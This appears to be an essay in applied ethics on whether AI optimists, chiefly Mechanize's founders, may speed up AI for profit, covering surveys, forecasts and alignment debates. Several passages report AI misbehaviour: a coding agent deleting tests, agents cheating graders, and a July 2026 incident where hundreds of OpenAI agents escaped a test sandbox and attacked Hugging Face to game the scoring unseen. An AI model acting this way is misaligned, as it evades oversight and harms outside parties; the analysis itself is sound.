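# Whether expecting AI to go well justifies building it for profit

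## The argument, its terms and the Mechanize case

Capabilities work is research, engineering or data production that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more. Examples include designing a larger language model and writing the practice problems on which a model learns to repair software. People who do capabilities work disagree about where it leads. Some fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. Others expect it to bring the largest improvement in human life ever, and see nothing wrong with earning a good living by speeding it up. Whether these optimists are right to do this work is a question in applied ethics, and the answer depends partly on moral theory and partly on forecasts about a technology that is still being developed.

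Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and the term also covers research towards that goal. If a user asks a coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming jobs on its own) to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests, that is a failure of alignment because the user never wanted them deleted. The agent may have been able to fix the program. The line between alignment research and capabilities work is not always clear. A hard programming exercise with an automatic grader can make a model better at programming, or it can measure the model's current ability, which safety researchers want to know before anyone releases it.

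Full automation means that AI and robots do virtually all the work that people now do for pay. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some people fear that the first could lead to the second, because systems able to run the whole economy would also be able to take it over, and might do so if alignment fails. Someone who finds this likely will see work on AI capabilities as reckless, while someone who finds it far-fetched will see it as ordinary engineering with unusually large benefits.

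### Mechanize, from launch to Google

On 17 April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced Mechanize, a startup whose declared goal was full automation. All three came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group co-founded by Besiroglu in 2022 that studies what drives AI progress and forecasts its effects. They wrote in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that the startup would produce "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data". They thought the AI models of the time were too unreliable to replace a worker, because the models handled long stretches of text badly and could not stick to a long plan. To fix this, they planned to simulate whole jobs, including the parts that exam-style tests leave out, such as coordinating with colleagues, coping with interruptions and finishing long tasks that have no clear mark of success.

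The founders were betting that most of the value of AI lies in automating ordinary labour, and less of it in superhuman research by "geniuses in a data center". They cited total wages of around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, and called the resulting market "absurdly large", though total wages may not measure what automation is worth. They wanted to realise this potential "as soon as possible", although two of them had recently estimated that AI this powerful was decades away.

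Mechanize went on to sell environments, which are bundles of tasks that its engineers put together for training AI models. It tells prospective engineers to think of a "task" as a take-home assessment for a coding agent, with a prompt describing what to do, enough time and space to build a complicated solution, and a grader or rubric that scores the result. An AI company has its model attempt the tasks repeatedly, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high score more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), and it means that a model can practise any job for which somebody can write a decent grader. Mechanize's examples are building a new feature, reorganising a body of code and debugging an application.

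Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* proposes training models first on data from human professionals doing the job, then with RL in custom environments that capture more of the job's complexity. The company does not train models itself. It sold to the leading AI labs, and as of May 2026 it had no plans for consumer products in the foreseeable future. The people who built the environments therefore did not decide what to do with the trained models, and this division of labour matters for the moral argument.

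Mechanize's first backers were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; the AI researcher Sholto Douglas; and Marcus Abramovitch. In a job advert, the company also names Jeff Dean, for many years one of Google's most senior engineers.

The launch drew quick and unfriendly reactions, some of which Dyos (2025) collected for Fortune in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another user of X took the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to capabilities work all along. Much of the anger came from people who had thought Epoch was on the side of safety, some of whom also asked what the founders owed to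 the funders who had supported it on that understanding. Defenders answered that Epoch's job had been to measure and forecast AI, not to campaign for caution, and that the founders had publicly argued for years that the usual case for AI risk was weak. One worried onlooker asked the founders to explain in detail why they expected the work to do more good than harm, and called for an open debate about it.

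According to Dyos, Besiroglu told TechCrunch that human pay would rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform", and that people whose wages fell would still have rents, dividends and government welfare. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the company's purpose, because if AI does all the work, no complementary roles remain. Six months later the founders themselves called it a mistake to hope that there will always be a place for human labour. They argued that AI will assist workers in the short run and replace them in the long run. The claim about rising wages therefore covers the transition at most. After that, how people fare will depend on income from sources other than work, and on who gets it.

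That later argument appeared in an essay of 6 October 2025, *The future of AI is already written*, and came closer to the account the onlooker had asked for. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) spend most of the essay arguing that full automation will arrive whatever anyone decides, and only the last part arguing that it is desirable. The essay ends: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Critics said that anyone who really believed full automation was good would have spent the essay showing it. That is a bit unfair, since a short argument can be sound, but the moral premises are thin, and a reader has to fill them in from Barnett's other writing.

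On 24 April 2026 Mechanize announced a $9.1 million investment from Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. The investment valued the company at $500 million, including the new money, so the investors got less than 2% of it. In August Business Insider reported that Google and Mechanize were discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize had about 35 people at the time, according to Dina (2026) in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, so the deal would come to more than $40 million per employee.

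According to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), Google would hire some of the company's staff to evaluate and develop models, and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, rather than buy it outright. Some companies choose this structure because a full acquisition tends to attract antitrust regulators. Google wanted help with programming, where OpenAI and Anthropic had won over many developers with their coding agents. On 12 September the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a further Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal. Its article, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), added that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from August. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the talks, when the terms could still change, so Google may have paid a different amount.

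In August the company still said on its website that its current focus was software engineering and its long-term goal was to automate all valuable work.

### The argument in four premises

Call someone an optimistic developer if he or she does capabilities work, at least partly for gain, and expects advanced AI to turn out well. The founders of Mechanize are the clearest example anyone could ask for. A reasonable reconstruction of the case for what they do has four premises:

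1. Advanced AI will probably go well.
2. Getting it sooner would bring large benefits.
3. A person may do work that he or she reasonably believes to be beneficial.
4. Taking money for such work does not make it wrong.

Therefore an optimistic developer may build more capable AI for profit.

There is a gap between the first two premises and the third, because an outcome that is probably good can still carry a serious risk. A drug that saves nine patients in ten and kills the tenth is worth giving to people who are dying anyway, but not to people with a cold. To call the work beneficial, a developer has to believe that the gains from speeding up AI outweigh any danger this adds, which is a stronger belief than that AI will probably go well.

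Barnett accepts the stronger belief. Replying to critics of the October essay, he wrote that he thinks a violent AI takeover is unlikely but not impossible. He added that pausing AI development would not make a takeover much less likely, and that even if it did, the probability is low enough that the billions of lives faster AI could save would justify the risk. So he does not need a very strong form of premise 1, only that the risk is small relative to the benefit and that delay is a poor way to reduce it.

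Barnett uses "well" in a less familiar sense. He distinguishes two ways in which humans might lose power to AI systems. In one, the systems seize it by force, which he counts as bad. In the other, humans willingly hand it over, through law and commerce, to AIs that have acquired legal rights and do the work of running society. He expects that to be good, or at least neutral, and says it is the outcome he hopes to be working towards. Under the definition given earlier, a handover that people could never reverse would be an existential catastrophe even if they agreed to it. Two people could therefore make the same predictions about the next fifty years and still disagree about premise 1, because they disagree about whether such a handover counts as going well.

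One of the critics pressed him on a case in which AIs legally buy up farmland for other uses and, over months or years, large numbers of people become unable to feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be terrible, but he thinks it unlikely because automation would make society so rich that keeping every human comfortable would be easy. Money would reach people through welfare programmes, charity, family, dividends, the sale of assets, and the few jobs in which customers prefer a human, perhaps including childcare. The critic was unconvinced, with some reason. Workers today can claim a share of what the economy produces because employers need them. If employers no longer did, society might well be rich, but people who own nothing would have lost their best means of insisting on a share.

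The founders support premise 2 with much more than the promise of cheap goods. Barnett and colleagues write of cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today, an end to chronic pain, sharper minds, a greater capacity for joy, and an unprecedented age of invention. Timing matters to people alive today because a cure that arrives in 2060 instead of 2040 is no use to someone who dies in 2050. On this view, each year of delay means that some people die before a cure that could have helped them, which puts them in the position of the dying patients for whom the risky drug might be a good bet.

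Barnett has also explained that he judges whether to accelerate AI from two moral standpoints. The first is close to the existing-people view, which counts only the interests of people who are alive now or sure to live. He finds the case for acceleration fairly strong on this view. The second is an impartial utilitarian standpoint, which weighs the long-run welfare of every sentient being equally. Here he finds the arguments for delay weak and very uncertain, and he withholds judgement on whether acceleration does net harm. He gives both standpoints substantial weight, so the clearer case under the first leads him to favour acceleration.

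This is a respectable way to decide under moral uncertainty, but an argument can be uncertain and its stakes still enormous. Barnett replies that nobody can reliably predict how today's choices will affect the world millions of years from now, so calculations that depend on the far future deserve little trust. That is a fair objection to some long-range calculations, but a much weaker answer to the ordinary worry about extinction, which is that AI might kill the people alive at the time. Those deaths also count among the effects on existing people, where Barnett thinks his case is strongest.

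Premise 3 drew the sharpest moral objection. A critic asked Barnett what gives AI companies the right to gamble with eight billion lives merely because the people in charge find the odds acceptable. Barnett replied as a moral subjectivist, someone who thinks moral judgements ultimately rest on what individuals find acceptable. He doubts any objective morality exists, and is not sure he would follow it if it did. He also described himself as a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, and said he sees little moral difference between causing harm and letting it happen. If there is no difference, holding back a technology that would have saved lives is as bad as killing the people it would have saved.

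The subjectivist reply is his weakest argument on the subject. If nothing stands above personal preference, the critic's preference for condemning him is just as legitimate, and neither has given the other a reason. Premise 3 does not depend on subjectivism, because it includes the word "reasonably". People impose risks on strangers all the time, by driving or by running chemical plants, and most of us accept this when the benefit is real and the person has taken proper care in judging the danger. The optimistic developer can argue that he meets that standard without settling whether morality is objective. He then owes the strangers evidence, and he may also owe them a say, since the public helped make the rules for drivers and chemical plants.

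Hardly anyone attacks premise 4 directly. Surgeons charge for operations, and that doesn't make the operations worse. Mechanize's founders were open about the money from the first day. Pay can be a problem for premise 3, because someone who stands to gain from believing that AI will go well may believe it too easily.

Barnett calls speeding up AI morally acceptable as long as adequate safety measures accompany it, a condition the October essay leaves out. This changes the conclusion, because capabilities work is then permissible only while somebody keeps the safety work up to standard. In Mechanize's case, that depended on its customers, the labs, which trained and tested the models and decided when to release them. An engineer writing coding tasks in San Francisco could meet the condition only by judging how careful the buyers were and being willing to lose the sale if he thought one of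 them careless. Besiroglu is now somewhat closer to these safety decisions, since he works inside a company that trains and releases its own models. Barnett also gives no test for what counts as adequate. Without one, it is hard to say what would show that the condition had failed, so it restricts very little.

### Right, permitted, or not to blame

Even if all four premises hold, it is unclear what they would prove, because people who defend a capabilities job may mean different things. They may mean that the work is right, in that it makes the world better and there is good reason to do it. They may mean only that it is permitted, so nobody can demand that the developer stop, even if he could be doing something better with his life. Or they may mean that the developer doesn't deserve blame, even if the work is wrong.

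All of these appear in the Mechanize dispute. Barnett and colleagues argue that the work is right when they call it "desirable to accelerate, rather than delay, the inevitable". Barnett on his own makes the weaker claim that the choice is morally acceptable. He withholds judgement on whether acceleration does net harm in the long run, so he can hardly claim that it is right from every standpoint. Defenders of the founders often made a different claim, that the founders were acting on what they sincerely believed. One critic replied that acting on a belief does not make the act any less bad. That is true, but the defenders could accept it without changing what they had said about blame.

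Lawyers and philosophers distinguish between a justification and an excuse. A justification shows that an act was right, while an excuse lowers the blame for an act that was wrong. If a passer-by smashes the window of a locked car on a hot day to get a baby out, he has a justification. He has only an excuse if the baby turns out to be a lifelike doll, because the car's owner then has a genuine complaint, though few people would hold the mistake against him. Some philosophers would say that the passer-by still acted rightly, because he did what his evidence called for.

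Premise 3 relies on that more generous view, which lets a person do what he reasonably believes to be beneficial, whether or not the belief is true. If AI ends badly, the careful optimist will be in the position of the man with the doll, and philosophers could still disagree about whether he did wrong. On the stricter view, the premises as they stand would show at most that he had an excuse. Both views require him to have checked the facts before acting. A quick look is enough before breaking a car window, but when a technology's failure could be permanent, a reasonable person investigates for much longer and asks other people for their assessments.

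An excuse is also of little use in advance, because it helps someone who has already acted on an honest mistake. A programmer who is weighing a job offer and suspects that the work is wrong cannot count on being excused later, because he would be taking the job despite his suspicion. He needs a justification, or at least good grounds for thinking that the work is permitted.

### Optimists, worried insiders and people who do it for the money

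Three engineers at the same AI company could write much the same code for the same salary and need entirely different defences of their work.

The optimistic developer relies on the four premises. The worried insider thinks the risk is grave and works at an AI company in the hope of lowering it. He rejects premise 1, so his defence rests on the claim that his presence makes the outcome safer, not on evidence that AI will go well. Anthropic is the usual example of a company founded on such grounds. When a critic of the launch likened Mechanize to Anthropic, a commenter who works at Anthropic objected that its founders had expressly aimed to make AI go well, while Mechanize hardly claimed to be altruistic at all. The remaining engineer believes that the work does harm and does it for the money. He cannot appeal to premise 3, because he does not believe that the work is beneficial. About the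 best he can say is that somebody else would have done it.

During the dispute over the launch, one participant sorted the possibilities for the founders slightly differently. They might think the work harmful and do it for their own benefit, think it harmless because they wanted to think so, or think it harmless and have reached that belief honestly. This scheme leaves out the worried insider, reasonably, since nobody had accused the founders of being worried, but it adds a division among the optimists. The participant remarked that if only results matter, the difference between an honest belief and a convenient one doesn't matter in itself, though it may still affect how others ought to respond. The difference matters a great deal to the argument from the four premises, since a belief that someone holds because it benefits them is not reasonable, even if it is true.

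The same participant guessed that the founders' views were sincere, since they had voiced doubts about the standard safety arguments long before there was a company to profit from them. The record mostly supports this, but an earlier comment by Barnett complicates it. About two years before the October essay, he described a future in which AI takes over nearly all labour, humans retire and hand over real power, the AI systems' values drift, and humanity ends up powerless or extinct. He called this somewhat likely and very bad, and said he was not sure what to do about it. In 2025 a critic found the comment and read the change of tone as rationalisation. Barnett answered that his views had changed, but by less than it seemed. He said he had failed at the time to separate violent loss of power from the peaceful kind, and that the scenario was still his best guess at how things could go wrong.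 His doubts about a sudden AI revolt do seem to predate Mechanize, so the company cannot have caused them. It is harder to tell when he became comfortable with a gradual handover, and outsiders have little evidence about that except his own account of what he meant.

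## Checking whether the optimism is warranted

Sincerity would not be enough even if outsiders could prove it. The mathematician W. K. Clifford made this point in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with the story of a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that it has survived many storms, trusts in Providence and watches it leave with an easy mind. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

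Clifford held the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. He accepted that the owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but wrote that "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2017). The owner had become confident by silencing his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford then supposed that the ship had arrived safely, and judged the owner just as guilty, because luck has no bearing on whether he was entitled to his belief. By the same reasoning, a good outcome from AI would not show that the optimistic developers had been entitled to expect it.

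Clifford thought that a shipowner who is certain of his ship should still have her examined, but he doubted that someone already convinced could investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. That is a reason to bring in a shipwright who has no stake in the voyage.

Clifford's shipowner could have asked shipwrights to inspect his ship, but nobody has built advanced AI before, and a developer who waited for proof that it would go well would wait forever. William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that some choices cannot wait for proof, and that declining to choose has consequences too. A developer who counts the lives lost to delay can use this argument. But James was defending a right to believe at one's own risk, and the shipowner was risking the emigrants' lives. One can fairly ask the developer to have looked hard for evidence against his view and to say beforehand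 what would change his mind.

Philosophers disagree about how much blame someone deserves for failing to inquire. Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), discussed a doctor who harms a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not read the journal that would have warned him. Smith called the failure to read the journal a "benighting act" and asked whether the doctor is to blame only for that failure or also for the injury that followed from it.

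Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that we must trace blame back further than that. If the doctor thought he had read enough, his failure to read more also came from ignorance, and we have to ask whether he was to blame for that ignorance. Rosen held that we can stop tracing only at something the person did while knowing it was wrong. Such moments are hard to detect, so he concluded that we can seldom be confident in blaming anyone who acts from ignorance. Critics find this too lenient because it excuses a man who is too arrogant to think of checking.

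The founders of Mechanize are in a different position from the doctor because they know the arguments about AI risk. They spent years at Epoch among people who worry about it. If they went wrong, it was in weighing those arguments, which is harder for an outsider to judge. Even if Rosen is right, that would at most excuse their work without justifying it.

### When the most optimistic person decides

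Careful people can still produce a bad decision if each is free to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the problem. Suppose ten people are considering a project that any one of them could launch and that would do one unit of net harm. They have the same information and weigh it equally well. Their estimates of the project's effect scatter around the truth with a standard deviation (a typical error) of one unit, and their errors are independent.

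Each of them then has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a beneficial one. Even if none of them is greedy or careless, the chance that at least one of the ten makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. On average, the most optimistic of the ten overestimates the project's value by about 1.5 units, so a project that does one unit of harm looks to him as if it does half a unit of good. If the ten voted on the launch, a majority would favour it about once in 500 times.

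Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the project and voting on it. Someone who cannot consult the others can ask why he might turn out to be the only one willing to go ahead. The most likely reason would be that he has overestimated the benefits.

AI development fits this model loosely. No single startup launches advanced AI, and researchers who read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote would correct fewer of them than in the example. But the selection effect is real, since people who found or join capabilities companies are disproportionately optimistic. Agreement among colleagues there is therefore weak evidence that the optimism is warranted. The curse also works in reverse. If any one of ten people can veto a project, the most pessimistic decides, and good projects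 get blocked. Barnett, who thinks that societies usually regulate new technology too heavily, could reasonably cite this half of the argument.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys can give a developer some idea of how unusual his optimism is. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round. AI Impacts asked some participants how likely they thought future advances in AI were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

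AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the sample | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
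| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving such outcomes at least 10% | 38–51%, depending on the question | 51%, all versions combined |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. Even without the most extreme tenth, the 1,321 answers to the extinction question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

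In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, as Grace and colleagues report. So premise 1, that advanced AI will probably go well, is a mainstream opinion, but many who hold it also see a risk that nobody would accept on a flight. A developer who treats the risk as negligible is more confident than about half of these optimists.

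The researchers also disagreed about what to do. In 2024, AI Impacts asked them which worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace was chosen by 34%, a slower one by 34%, and the current one by 29%. The share who wanted development to go much slower had risen from 5% to 9%. The researchers agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

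More recent polls use smaller or different samples. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online survey of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of these, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. Almost four in ten wanted the most advanced systems slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that more than half wanted development slowed or stopped.

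The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked AI practitioners and the public comparable questions and got 33% and 10%. The lower figures may reflect a change of mood or just a different sample. Both studies found practitioners far more hopeful than the public, whose lives are also at stake.

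*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates sound more alarming, but a loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe. That is far from extinction, so the estimates are little evidence for or against premise 1.

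The 2024 AI Impacts sample probably includes few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. People who work at or advise these companies disagree about the risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% in an interview series published by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety team members are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council,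 dismisses the doomsday arguments as science fiction in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

Alarmed people may be more likely to answer all these surveys, which would make their views look more common than they are. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated the size of this effect. Roughly 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. If researchers who worry about the risk were three times as likely to reply, the true share would still be about 20%. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but they could not directly observe the opinions of people who never answered.

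The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded, so someone planning a company around full automation could quote the forecast that suits the plan. The 2042 date in the table is for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, and the group could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

Above all, nobody can check how well AI researchers estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Agreement among them would prove little by itself, because people who read the same arguments may share the same errors. Kauk also asked 241 language models the extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the humans' did. He thinks the models probably reproduce what people have written, including published surveys.

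The extinction question also covers permanent disempowerment, so some respondents may have included the peaceful handover that Barnett hopes for in their answers. A developer needs to know how much his own work adds to the danger, but the surveys ask about AI as a whole, so they can't replace an argument about that work.

### The founders' forecasts

Some of the founders' own forecasts can already be compared with events. Besiroglu and Erdil explained their forecasts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) went through the conversation and disagreed with most of it.

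They expected a full remote worker, an AI that can do everything a person does in a job at a computer, between 2040 and 2045. Their main reason was computing power. By their account, the computation used for AI had grown about tenfold a year for ten years, and major new abilities had arrived roughly every three years. They thought perhaps three more tenfold increases were affordable, after which breakthroughs would come more slowly. They also stressed that much of a job lies outside its obvious tasks. For example, an AI that books flights doesn't replace a travel agent, because travel agents mostly do other things.

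Mowshowitz replied that developers were also getting more out of each unit of computing power, and that AI was already speeding up their work. He also argued that AI could have a large effect on jobs without doing everything. If it can do 90% of the work in ten jobs, one person can do the rest, and the other nine are no longer needed.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Besiroglu and Erdil did not expect one soon. They thought progress had come mostly from scale, and AI systems lacked important research skills, such as choosing which questions are worth asking.

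It is too early to judge the predicted date of 2040 to 2045, which is close to the median AI Impacts had collected four months before the podcast. But measured progress has been faster than their tone suggested. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers evaluated AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models from spring 2024 succeeded roughly 60% of the time, and success had passed 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

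The founders could accept these numbers and keep their date, because a job is more than a set of separate tasks. If a job needs ten consecutive steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all ten correctly only 35% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Mertens and colleagues also found that abilities improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps. That fits the founders' picture of steady automation quite well, but it fits less well with a wait of fifteen or twenty years.

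Their forecast about agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, already looks too slow. They expected AI developers to solve it in three to five years, which means 2028 at the earliest. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems together, as described below. The agents pursued a goal through many steps that nobody had laid out for them. This does not show that agents can run an office, because breaking into computers is only one kind of work, and AI does it unusually well.

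The founders' doubts about an intelligence explosion are harder to test. In the Cybernews survey, 26% of researchers thought that AI systems able to help build better versions of themselves already existed, and another 21% expected them within two years, but these are opinions about a loosely defined ability. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers described a gradual route from programming assistants to systems that carry out whole research cycles. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence, though they differed widely on its timing and speed. The founders may be right about the feedback loop, but they can't treat its absence as the settled view of the field.

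These forecasts matter to the moral argument because the founders' optimism depends partly on having time. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is twenty years off, then automating office work brings practical benefits now and leaves two decades to make later systems safe. If it is five years off, the same work uses up some of the little time left. Mowshowitz considers timing the central disagreement, and says that accelerating practical automation could make sense if the founders are right about it. An error in the forecasts would therefore weaken premise 1, and would weaken the assumption that going faster adds little danger even more. It would also limit premise 2, because nobody can bring forward by ten years something that will arrive in five. It would not affect the claim that AI systems are easy to align, for which Barnett has separate arguments.

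### Whether current models do what people want

Barnett made his case for easy alignment when GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was among the best models available. He had tested it for dozens of hours and found its moral reasoning better than a large share of humans', including on strange thought experiments that were almost certainly not in its training data. The model could also have been hiding different aims, or have understood human morality without being motivated by it, but Barnett thought the simpler explanation was that good behaviour generalises to new situations, like other things models learn.

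He knew that success with GPT-4 did not guarantee success with a system smarter than its makers. For that, he relied on the idea that judging work is usually easier than producing it. People should therefore be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than them is behaving badly, and train it accordingly. That AI can then help them judge a smarter one, and so on.

One reader objected that, by this reasoning, a model as weak as GPT-2 could have supervised GPT-4 through a chain of models of intermediate size. OpenAI's researchers had tried such chains, with each model training a slightly larger one. The chains helped on chess puzzles but not when models had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, a task much closer to alignment. Barnett could answer that GPT-2 understood almost nothing, whereas his chain would start with a model that already understands what people want. Whether that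 difference is enough is an empirical question that his hours of conversation with GPT-4 could not settle.

The founders returned to the risk in November 2025 in an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, for offering parables and analogies instead of evidence. This complaint has merit, because if a theory holds that AI systems will behave well until they are strong enough to win, no amount of good behaviour counts against it. But a danger that is hard to test for can still be real, and optimists also need to say what would count against their view. If they treat years of helpful chatbots as evidence that alignment is easy, they have to accept some kind of bad behaviour as evidence against that.

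The events of July 2026 may be evidence against the optimism. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents when they escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could game it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, and other AI developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

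A pessimist would see this as close to what the theory predicted. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack an outside company, but the agents did so anyway in pursuit of a score. Barnett had judged GPT-4 law-abiding based on conversations, while this failure came from agents working in large numbers and out of sight. It also exposes a weakness in his chain of supervision, because even if judging an action is easier than producing it, somebody has to see the action first, and no team reads 70,000 messages as they arrive.

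An optimist can point out that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so their hacking is not very surprising. Their aim appears to have been narrow, and the investigators' account of it contains nothing about seizing power or harming people. About 500 of the agents did not take part. The isolation failed, but engineers know how to work on that kind of fault. Within weeks, outsiders published an account of what went wrong. OpenAI also paused some of its training. Barnett has long predicted that society will respond strongly to trouble from AI, and he can claim some support from these responses.

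That last reply assumes that AI systems will fail visibly while the damage is still small. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rejects this assumption in the title of his essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). In it, he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The Hugging Face attack was discovered, but that doesn't show how a more capable system would behave if it had learned to avoid getting caught.

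How much the incident should change an optimist's mind depends on how likely he thought such an incident was beforehand, both in a world heading for catastrophe and in one where alignment is easy. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks the incident was twice as likely in the first world as in the second. His odds double to 2 to 19, and his estimate rises to about 9.5%. If he thinks badly isolated agents would have done the same in either world, he should stay at 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but an optimist who refuses to say which case he is in can no longer claim to go by the evidence, which was the strongest part of his argument.

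The agents' focus on the scoring also matters for the graded training tasks that Mechanize sold. Training on such tasks rewards whatever the grader accepts. If the grader accepts only what a user would want, training can improve a model's behaviour as well as its skill, but if the model can cheat the grader, training rewards cheating. An optimist who writes these tasks can therefore try to cheat his own graders, record how often models succeed, and decide in advance how much cheating would make him stop selling the tasks.

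## What the chance of profit adds, and what it distorts

A developer who sells graded training tasks has a financial reason to tolerate a lot of cheating before he stops selling them. Mechanize's launch announcement put the size of the market next to the promise of abundance, as if one supported the other. Whether it does depends on what people mean when they say that the chance to profit from automation justifies the work. They may mean only that it isn't shameful to earn money from a good deed, that the profit shows how much good they are doing, or that they are entitled to take any lawful opportunity, whether or not it does good.

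### Earning money from good work

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges a child the same fair price as everyone else because an honest reputation is good for trade. Kant thought the shopkeeper did the right thing but deserved no moral credit for it. The optimistic developer doesn't need moral credit to justify his work, because if speeding up AI is good, it is still good when he gets rich from it.

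If the case for building AI rests entirely on its benefits, profit adds nothing to it. Barnett's own defence is based on the lives that faster AI could save, not on anybody's income. A developer who plans to give his profits away can also count the good his gifts would do, though the recipients may not be the people who bear the risk. If he wants the money for his family, he needs a further argument that he may favour them over strangers.

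A money motive can become a problem when good conduct stops being profitable, as with the shopkeeper who is honest only while honesty pays. Barnett accepts acceleration only alongside adequate safety measures. A developer who cares about the benefits and one who cares about the money behave identically until a careless buyer appears. The first would then turn the buyer away, while the second would look for reasons to think the buyer careful.

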